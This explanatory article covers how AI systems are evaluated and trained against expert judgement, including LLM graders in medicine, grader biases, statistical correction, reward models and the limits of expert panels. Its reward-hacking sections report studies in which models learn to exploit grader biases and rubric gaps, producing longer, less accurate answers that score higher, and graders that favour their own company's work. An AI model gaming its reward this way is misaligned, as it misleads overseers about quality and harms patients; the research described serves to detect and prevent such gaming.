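A grader can agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other by repeating their most common mistake. Suppose 70% of physicians wrongly believe that an answer gives a safe dose. Two physicians picked at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A grader that calls the dose safe will agree with 70% of physicians and be wrong. The HealthBench data can't rule this out, because they contain physicians' opinions and no independent record of which were right.

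The result supports the narrower claim that, on criteria like these, replacing one physician with GPT-4.1 should change the average score about as little as replacing her with another physician.

#### Where the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Specialty made little difference. The physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split on those in between.

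Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a disagreement. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself had no measurable effect. Adding the missing facts to a case can therefore make grades somewhat more reliable, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Other tests of graders

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval's grader on GPT-5. They scored each comparison as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

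The gap of 5 points is larger than it looks, because two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, which puts the automated grader about 16 points above chance and the experts about 21. The researchers left out 12 of the 220 published tasks, mostly because the grader could not use the internet, run the necessary programming languages or process sounds other than speech. They offer the automated grader as a cheaper proxy and still recommend expert grading.

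Later users of GDPval have chosen other graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the grader to estimate how much valuable work AI systems do for the energy they consume. Gemini agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is a better grader than OpenAI's.

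#### ClinConsensus

Zheng and colleagues tested their graders on more decisions than HealthBench did. ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, all with equal weight. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judged the answers of 11 models to 250 of the cases, which produced 82,500 decisions that both groups had made. The groups' macro-F1 with each other ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers, and averaged 0.772. The table shows how three graders compared with each group:

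| Grader | Macro-F1 with first group | Macro-F1 with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Qwen3-8B is a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, and even before the extra training it agreed with the physicians at least as well as GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1 was too strict, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

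A strict grader can still be useful for comparing systems. GPT-5.1 and the trained grader ranked the same model first and shared four of their top five. But a hospital that used a strict grader and required systems to meet half the criteria might reject one that its own physicians would have passed.

The trained grader's results probably overstate how well it would do elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues tested it on answers from models it had not seen in training, but the cases and at least some of the physicians seem to have been the same. The grader could have learned how those physicians interpret those criteria. A stricter test would use new cases and new physicians.

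#### RubricsTree

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google (2026) built RubricsTree, a grader for assistants that use data from watches and other health sensors to advise people. It has more than 100 yes-or-no checks, arranged in a tree from broad topics down to specific facts. For each question, a model follows only the branches that apply.

The researchers compared it with an existing grader that scores answers by general principles, using six experts who had not helped to write the checks. These are the kappas between the graders and the experts:

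| Type of question | General principles | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Action plans | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
| Explanations | 0.304 | 0.657 |
| Overall | 0.431 | 0.787 |

This is good evidence that narrow questions produce more agreement than broad ones. Agreeing on whether an answer mentions the patient's resting heart rate is much easier than agreeing on whether the answer is "helpful". But experts and a grader can agree perfectly about the heart rate and both miss a dangerous recommendation that no check covers.

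### Known faults

#### Errors that the rubric did not anticipate

A grader that checks only the items on its list can give full marks to a dangerous answer. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Rubrics Fail* with two answers that are identical except for a drug dose, which is a hundred times too high in one. The grader gave them indistinguishable scores.

To find out how common this is, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests. A second model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, two per answer. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis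 or care. Yet the altered answer often got the same score as the original.

In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, criteria that required the grader to check a specific fact were twice as likely as others to distinguish the correct answer from the false one. Removing those criteria raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. General criteria about relevance or completeness helped little, because a false answer can be relevant and complete.

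Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria for known types of error and, separately, having a model check the answer's claims against retrieved sources. Both methods caught some of the missed errors, but both also produced objections to the original answers. A hospital using either check would need someone to separate real errors from false alarms.

#### Preference for length and for its own style

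Automated graders may favor answers that are long or that resemble their own writing. In ClinConsensus, the overall correlation between length and score was only 0.056, but it rose to 0.212 when Zheng and colleagues compared answers from the same model and allowed for differences between cases. A longer answer has room to meet more criteria, so this correlation does not necessarily reflect a fault in the grader.

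The rubric can favour long answers even if the grader does not. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. A doctor who names the right treatment in two sentences will leave most of a 30-item list unmet, although the short answer may serve her patient better than a long one. A tester can check the grader separately by adding irrelevant sentences to an answer and seeing whether its score rises.

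GDPval's results suggest that its automated grader favours work in its own style. The grader agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with each other when it graded work by other companies' models, but it did worse on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Capable models' work is harder to grade, but that would not explain why the grader did worse on OpenAI's.

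#### Shared blind spots

A grader may also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. If a system recommends an outdated dose that was common in its training data, a grader trained on similar data may mark it correct. Specific criteria reduce this risk. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment with paired answers, the choice of grader mattered a lot under a generic rubric and much less when the rubric stated the relevant facts.

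Using several graders from different companies is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Zeinali and colleagues found that any two of three graders, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

#### Weakness on the hardest cases

Automated graders are least reliable on the cases where testers most need help. Even with the most specific rubrics, Farrow and colleagues' graders did not always score a correct answer above a false one when the error was hard to spot. RubricsTree matched the experts perfectly on health data, where the task is largely checking numbers, but less well on symptoms and explanations.

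Experts also disagree more on difficult cases, so their judgements are a less reliable test of the grader there. The tester should split the grader's results by how much the experts agreed, as she does with the system's. If the grader often contradicts unanimous experts, it is making mistakes that medical uncertainty doesn't explain.

These faults become more serious when developers also train a system to score well with the grader, because the system can learn to exploit them.

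### Correcting a grader with a small expert sample

A tester can estimate how often experts would approve of a system's answers even if her automated grader is imperfect. She can have experts grade a small sample of the same answers, measure how far off the grader is, and subtract that error from the grader's estimate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published a general form of this method in *Science* in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to automated graders.

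Suppose a grader passes 80% of 5,000 answers. Experts then grade 200 of them, chosen at random. On those 200, the grader passes 82% and the experts pass 74%, so the grader is 8 points too lenient:

Corrected rate = 80% − (82% − 74%) = 72%

The result is lower than the experts' 74% because the sample happened to contain slightly better answers than the full set. The grader passed 82% of the sample but 80% of all the answers, and the correction adjusts for that difference.

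#### Getting an interval

The uncertainty comes from two sources, the grader's rate on the N answers and the measurement of its error on the n that experts also graded:

Standard error = √(g × (1 − g) / N + v / n)

Here g is the share of all answers that the grader passes, and v is the variance of the difference between the grader's decision and the experts'. To find v, take the share of answers on which they disagree and subtract the square of the average difference. If they disagree on 28 of the 200, as in the macro-F1 example, v is 0.14 − 0.08², or 0.1336. The standard error is then:

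√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000 + 0.1336 / 200) = 0.026

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 72%, or about 67% to 77%. The 200 expert grades alone would give an interval of 68% to 80%, which is 12 points wide instead of 10. Without the grader, the tester would need about 275 expert grades to get the narrower interval, so in this example the 5,000 automated grades narrow it about as much as 75 more expert grades would.

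More automated grades would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert sample. Doubling that sample to 400 would narrow the interval to between 68% and 76%.

A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it disagreed with the experts on 50 of the 200 answers instead of 28, and was still 8 points too lenient, the interval would be 14 points wide, and the tester would do better to ignore the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2024 refinement called PPI++, which gives the grader less weight when its decisions predict the experts' decisions poorly.

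#### The sampling condition

The correction works only if the grader's error on the sample is typical of its error on all the answers. The simplest way to ensure this is to sample at random from the answers the tester wants to assess. If she picks short answers because experts can read them faster, and the grader scores long ones too high, she will underestimate its error. Expert grades of an earlier version's answers have the same problem, since the new version may make different mistakes.

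Each system in a comparison therefore needs its own sample of expert grades. If a grader is 8 points too lenient with its own company's model and 2 points too lenient with a competitor's, a single correction of 5 points would still leave the first model with a 6-point advantage. The experts should grade without seeing the grader's decisions. If the developer used some expert grades to adjust the grader, the tester needs new ones for the correction.

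Agnoli and colleagues made a similar correction to the results of another tool, which checked whether the pages cited in Google's overviews supported the overviews' statements. They checked 100 statements by hand and disagreed with the tool on 19. They found support the tool had missed for 16 of those and no support for the other 3, so the tool's figure for the share of supported statements was 13 points too low on the sample. After the correction, they estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support.

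Their medical scores are harder to correct because OpenAI's physicians graded chatbots' replies, and GPT-4.1 may make different errors when grading Google's search summaries. Measuring those errors would require physicians to grade a random sample of the summaries.

The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't show which of the 5,000 answers the grader got wrong. A small sample can easily miss rare, dangerous errors. The tester can have experts read extra answers of the riskiest kinds, such as those that recommend a drug dose, as long as she weights each kind by its true share of all answers when she calculates the corrected rate.

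## Training a system on expert judgement

Developers also use expert judgement to train systems. A developer can have the system copy experts' decisions or work out the goals behind them, or can reward the system for answers that experts would approve of. Experts can't grade the millions of answers that training produces, so the reward usually comes from a stand-in, such as an automated grader.

### Copying expert decisions

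The simplest method is imitation. The developer collects cases with the experts' answers, shows them to the system one at a time, and adjusts the system slightly each time to make the expert's answer more probable. The Glasgow researchers used this method to train a separate model on each intensive-care consultant's ratings.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe several weaknesses of training a system to imitate examples. This training doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so a wrong dose may count no more than an unusual choice of words. The system also learns to copy bad examples along with good ones. And once it makes a mistake that no expert would make, it is in a situation the examples don't cover.

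Expert demonstrations of long tasks are expensive, so some developers use a stronger model as the teacher. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 office tasks across 612 occupations and trained three models on a teacher model's attempts at them. One model rose from 879 to 1565 on the GDPval-AA leaderboard's Elo scale. As Elo ratings are usually interpreted, this means graders would prefer its work to the untrained version's about 98% of the time. Switching to a stronger teacher added 235 points, and the trained models also picked up their teacher's working habits. No human expert demonstrated these tasks, so the models learned what the teacher would do, including its mistakes.

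Training on poor examples can make a system worse. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to copy summaries of the research plans in published papers. The summaries were vague, and the share of rubric criteria that the model's plans met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model copied the summaries' style, even their opening word, but began to ignore explicit requirements.

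### Inferring the experts' goals

A system that copies a doctor also copies her bad habits. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by inferring what she wants to achieve, so that the system can pursue the same goal in new situations, perhaps better than she does.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each result with a number, called a reward, and adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores higher. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose chance of infection is above 5% and nobody below. If she is rational, the threshold formula implies a harm-to-benefit ratio of 1:19.

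But she may not be rational. Here are two doctors who make identical decisions:

| | Harm to benefit | How she estimates the chance of infection | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate doctor | 1:19 | Correctly | Treats above 5% |
| Alarmed doctor | 1:9 | Doubles the true figure | Treats above 5% |

The alarmed doctor wants to treat above a 10% chance of infection, but she mistakes a 5% chance for 10%. She therefore treats the same patients as the accurate doctor, who wants to treat above 5%, and more cases of the same kind won't distinguish them. But a system should learn a different threshold from each. At a 7% chance, a system serving the accurate doctor's values should treat, while one serving the alarmed doctor's values should not, because she would withhold the drug herself if she knew the true figure.

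#### Why more data does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They call the process that turns a person's goals into actions a planner. If R is the reward she cares about, p is her planner and π is her behaviour in every situation, then:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the expert's behaviour, π. Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces π, since the planner could simply ignore the reward. For example, a doctor who wants to harm her patients but always picks the action that harms them least acts exactly like a doctor who wants to help them and always picks the best action.

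Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* points out that the programs for the kind doctor and the malicious doctor differ by only a couple of minus signs, so the malicious doctor's is barely longer. A realistic description of a person's biases takes a long program, so the simplest explanations are often useless, such as that the doctor's only goal is to do exactly what she did. The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language, so it is less certain than the proof that many explanations fit.

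#### Assumptions that people add

Researchers avoid this ambiguity by assuming something about how people choose:

- Full rationality: the expert always takes the best action by her own values. This assumption would treat the alarmed doctor as if she were the accurate one.
- Noisy rationality: the expert is more likely to take better actions, and her mistakes are random. This allows for occasional slips, but it interprets a consistent bias as a value. If she treats at 7% every time, the method concludes that she wants to.
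- Named biases: the expert has particular faults, such as giving too little weight to the distant future, and the method estimates those along with her goals. It works only if the list includes the faults she really has.
- Learning: people drop their mistakes with practice. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggests that if a small child often eats a cricket at first but reliably chooses the cupcake by the fiftieth meal, we can infer that she prefers the cupcake.

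Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observations alone aren't enough to learn what people value, so someone also has to supply assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone is being irrational.

In medicine, a developer can also ask doctors for their probability estimates and check their calibration. The alarmed doctor would say 14% for patients whose true chance is 7%. This distinguishes her from the accurate doctor, as long as she acts on the number she gives.

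### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is often easier for an expert to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, used such comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts:

1. Hired workers read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. The published data contain 64,832 of these comparisons.
2. The researchers trained a reward model, which gives each summary a score, to predict the workers' choices.
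3. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability:

Chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

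A system might find strange summaries that the reward model wrongly likes. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty when a summary was much more probable under the new model than under the original one:

Reward = score − β × ln(probability under new model / probability under original model)

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. This is good evidence that the method works for short summaries, but the judges were trained contract workers, and summarising a Reddit post takes no professional expertise.

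Comparisons have the same ambiguity as other decisions, because a worker who is too easily impressed by long summaries makes the same choices as one who values detail. The reward model seems to have learned or exaggerated a preference for longer summaries. When workers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

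### Using rubric scores as the reward

A rubric lets a doctor see what the system earns points for, which a reward model's scores alone don't show. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric, usually with a reference answer to work from. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, an automated grader (GPT-4o-mini) scored them against the rubric, and the training made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

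In one version, the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns. One of their examples is a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total requirement of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The table applies their standard weights to two invented answers:

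| Criterion | Weight | Gives all 780, with the formula | Gives 150, with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
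| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Interprets the test result for acidity | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | 5.3 | 2.0 (38%) | 1.9 (36%) |

The overdose scores slightly higher than the safe dose. In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, which lets the grader penalize the overdose heavily. That version did better overall.

These are the scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions that the researchers had kept out of training:

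| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly improved results on this measure, and a model with a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. However, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning its grading biases. The science model also improved on multiple-choice questions, where such biases matter much less.

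#### A gain that human experts judged

Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using research goals and rubrics extracted from published papers and a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and the work took 225 hours.

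The experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. The average rating rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the experts found the original model's plans more feasible, preferring the trained model's on that measure only 36% of the time. The grader had been poor at detecting wasted effort, so the training did little to discourage it.

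The researchers also trained a model on medical research goals, but only other models judged its plans. A majority vote of such models agreed with the machine-learning experts at a kappa of just 0.30, so the medical result is much less certain.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

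Score = true quality + the grader's biases + random error

Training can raise the score through better answers or through answers that exploit the biases. Researchers call the latter reward hacking.

Stiennon and colleagues measured this in 2020 by training several models with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the original model. People liked the summaries more after a little training but less after further training, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

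In 2023, Leo Gao and two colleagues studied overoptimisation more cheaply by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models to imitate it. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), they found that the problem persisted, though it was less severe when the imitating models were larger or had more training data.

#### Learning the grader's mistakes

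Rubrics have not solved the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with either a weak or a strong grader and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met but that all three panel models rejected.

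With the weak grader on medical questions, the share of apparent progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% by the end of training. On HealthBench, the model's score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the false share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made similar mistakes. They often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, assumed the answer meant something it didn't state, or gave credit for being on the right topic.

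#### Learning the rubric's gaps

Training with the strong grader still led to a different failure. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

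*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the practice of adding up points. Its researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, then graded it on HealthBench's usual rubrics and on a separate set of criteria that physicians had written and the training had not used. Those criteria ask whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. The table compares several ways of calculating the reward:

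| Reward in training | Usual rubrics | Physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria met | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Credit only for complete groups of criteria | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on sums replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

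Changing how the points combine recovered about a third of the loss, with the wording of the criteria unchanged. But when the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, which left nothing to add up, the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 36.9. So adding up points probably isn't the whole explanation, and the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for some of the rest.

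Imitation did better here than in the studies by Gunjal and Goel. A model that copied the answers supplied with the training data scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than the original model, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65% to 60%. The quality of the available answers may matter as much as the choice between imitation and rewards.

In both 2026 studies, models did the grading, even when physicians had written the criteria. The studies show that training scores can diverge from a stricter measure of quality, but not how far practising doctors' approval would have fallen.

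### Keeping some experts out of training

The main protection is to keep some judges, cases and criteria out of training. Separate judges can reveal whether a system has learned its grader's biases, new cases can reveal whether it has memorised the training cases, and separate criteria can reveal whether it has exploited gaps in the rubric. A developer needs all three, because the model trained on sums would have looked like a success if the researchers had tested it only on new cases with the usual kind of rubric.

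*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine for checking the grader used in training. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family both score the system's answers to unfamiliar questions. The developer tracks the gap between the scores and the share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met. Goel and colleagues used a similar check to decide when to stop training. Their training grader's scores kept rising after about step 120 while a stronger grader's began to diverge, so they used the version from step 100.

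Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the system write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it would assign to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the system learns the rubric's criteria. When it stopped rising, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving too.

Developers can also test a reward before training on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A doctor would know from those numbers that the reward needed fixing.

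If part of a decision has a checkable answer, such as a dose calculation, a program can check it directly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable answers with rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

#### Fresh expert review

Automated checks can miss the same errors as the training grader, so human experts should regularly read the system's latest answers. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model on everything collected so far. Goel and colleagues had the resources for only one round of expert review, at the end. They note that developers of the most advanced models would need human experts for the earlier checks too, since no stronger model exists to do them.

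A small review can catch a serious decline. If experts compare the old and new versions blind on 100 cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A review of that size can detect a new version that loses 70% of the time, but not one that loses 53%.

The experts should look for these signs that a system has learned the grader instead of the field:

- The training score rises while expert approval stays flat or falls.
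- Answers become much longer, and the main recommendation appears later in them.
- The system improves mostly on criteria that ask it to mention something.
- Experts prefer the older version when they judge without the rubric.

If the developer uses these reviews to choose between versions, the reviewers become part of the training process. If she picks the highest-rated of 20 versions, it will have scored best partly because it happened to suit those reviewers and cases. She therefore needs another panel, with new cases, to judge only the version she plans to release.

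## Finding out whether the experts are right

A second panel can show that a system has drifted from expert judgement, but not that expert judgement is correct. Physicians bled feverish patients for centuries, and a panel of the best physicians of that time would have marked any system wrong for refusing to do so. When a system and the experts disagree, the tester needs evidence independent of both.

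### Investigating a disagreement

A serious disagreement, such as one over whether to operate, has four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system erred | Its answer contradicts a fact in the case, or changes when the tester rewords the notes | It prescribes penicillin despite a recorded allergy |
| The experts erred | A test, a calculation or the results of many similar cases support the system | They overlook a dangerous interaction between two drugs |
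| Both answers are acceptable | Both sides estimate similar probabilities but weigh benefit and harm differently | At a 12% chance of infection, one side treats above 10% and the other above 15% |
| One side had information the other lacked | The disagreement disappears when both see the same facts | The doctor noticed that the patient was confused |

A tester can distinguish them in this order:

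1. Run the system again on the same case and ask the experts to confirm their answer. Some disagreements are typing errors or chance variation.
2. List what each side saw. Give each side the facts it lacked and ask again.
3. If they still disagree, ask both for their probabilities and reasons, which shows whether they differ about the facts or about the values.
4. Show both answers, without names, to experts who have not seen the case. Ask them which answers they would accept and what evidence would settle the matter.
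5. Get that evidence where possible, and record one of the four explanations or "unresolved".

The comparison of information comes early because a doctor who has examined the patient can look mistaken to someone who has read only the chart. The patient's later recovery or death is weak evidence of who was right, for the reasons that led MYCIN's developers to prefer expert judgement. A biopsy is better evidence of what disease the patient had, but it doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable given what was known at the time.

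The tester should also investigate a random sample of agreements, because a review limited to disagreements can raise a system's score but never lower it. Suppose a system agrees with the experts on 900 cases out of 1,000, and a review of the other 100 finds that the system was right in 40. Its score rises from 90% to 94%. But if both the system and the experts were wrong in 45 of the 900 agreements, the system was right in only 895 cases, or 89.5%.

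### Comparing experts with outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence, but thousands can show that experts keep making the same mistake. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, while the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

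Those reviews mixed medicine with psychology, education and other fields, and mostly compared overall accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) looked only at diagnosis and counted missed diseases separately from false alarms. It concluded that formulas were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No formula both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients than doctors did in any comparison. The method that missed fewer diagnoses generally raised more false alarms, so which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The review included few studies, and they tested formulas as a replacement for doctors' judgement rather than an aid to it.

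#### Outcomes that nobody observes

An outcome check often lacks some of the outcomes it needs, because the expert's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. If an algorithm would have released him, nobody can tell from his record whether that would have been a mistake.

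Judges see things that the data omit, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the people they release are probably safer than jailed people with the same record. An algorithm that learns only from released defendants will therefore underestimate the danger of those who were jailed. One remedy is to assume that experts are right wherever they consistently agree, and to fill in the jailed defendants' missing outcomes on that basis. This may help to train a system, but a tester can't use it to find out whether the experts are right.

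#### Bail decisions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around the problem by using differences between judges. Some New York judges release many more defendants than others, although cases reach them roughly at random.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judges' 90 and picks the riskiest 10 more to jail, which brings it to the same number jailed as the strict judges. If its remaining 80 defendants cause less trouble than the strict judges' 80, the algorithm chose better. All the defendants being compared were released, so their later behaviour is on record and the researchers never have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved.

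This comparison can show which additional defendants to jail, but not whether the algorithm could safely release someone whom even the lenient judges jailed. The study's best-known estimates cover both jailing and releasing more defendants, so they depend partly on assumptions about people whose behaviour nobody observed. By those estimates, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

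A judge may also have goals other than reducing missed court dates. If she releases a risky defendant because he is the only parent of two children and he then fails to appear, her decision will count as an error in the outcome check, even though she might make the same choice again.

#### Tests for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital, where doctors had to decide whom to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The tests are expensive and sometimes invasive, but a missed blockage can kill.

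The researchers trained a model on part of the data to predict, from facts available at the start of a visit, whether a test would lead to treatment. They used the model to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might be misjudging, then checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming the model was right when it disagreed with the doctors.

The results were on record for patients who had the test. On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which many health economists would consider reasonable. But the cost varied enormously with predicted risk, from about $1.35 million per year of life in the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients to $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life. Where to set the limit is a value judgement, but few people would set it high enough to justify testing the lowest-risk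 group.

Patients who didn't have the test were harder to assess. Doctors tested only 38.3% of those in the highest-risk group, but they were using information that the model lacked. If the model's predictions for high-risk untested patients had been correct, testing them would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times as many as the doctors' tests had found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. For some patients, they had recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), which the doctors had seen but which weren't among the main model's inputs. Adding the ECGs lowered the predicted risk of every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

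The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage in the 30 days after each visit, all of which they could observe without a test. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event. This group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, but the rate was also well above 2% in the few groups with the next-highest predicted risk.

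The doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, so the researchers looked separately at high-risk patients who had received neither the test nor an ECG. An ECG is cheap and harmless, so even a frail patient normally gets one if anyone suspects a heart problem. The rate among these patients was 4.3%, still more than twice the guideline's limit, which suggests that nobody had suspected a heart problem.

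They also compared patients who arrived during different shifts, since some teams tested more people than others. For the average patient, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference. For those with the highest predicted risk, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. The teams seemed to receive similar patients, but this was not a randomised trial, so another difference between shifts could explain part of the effect.

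The study also suggests that doctors weighed the facts they used fairly well but ignored many small clues and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 facts about each patient, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. National insurance records showed a similar mixture of too much and too little testing, although they contained no ECGs and didn't allow a comparison of shifts.

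### Scoring a system against mistaken experts

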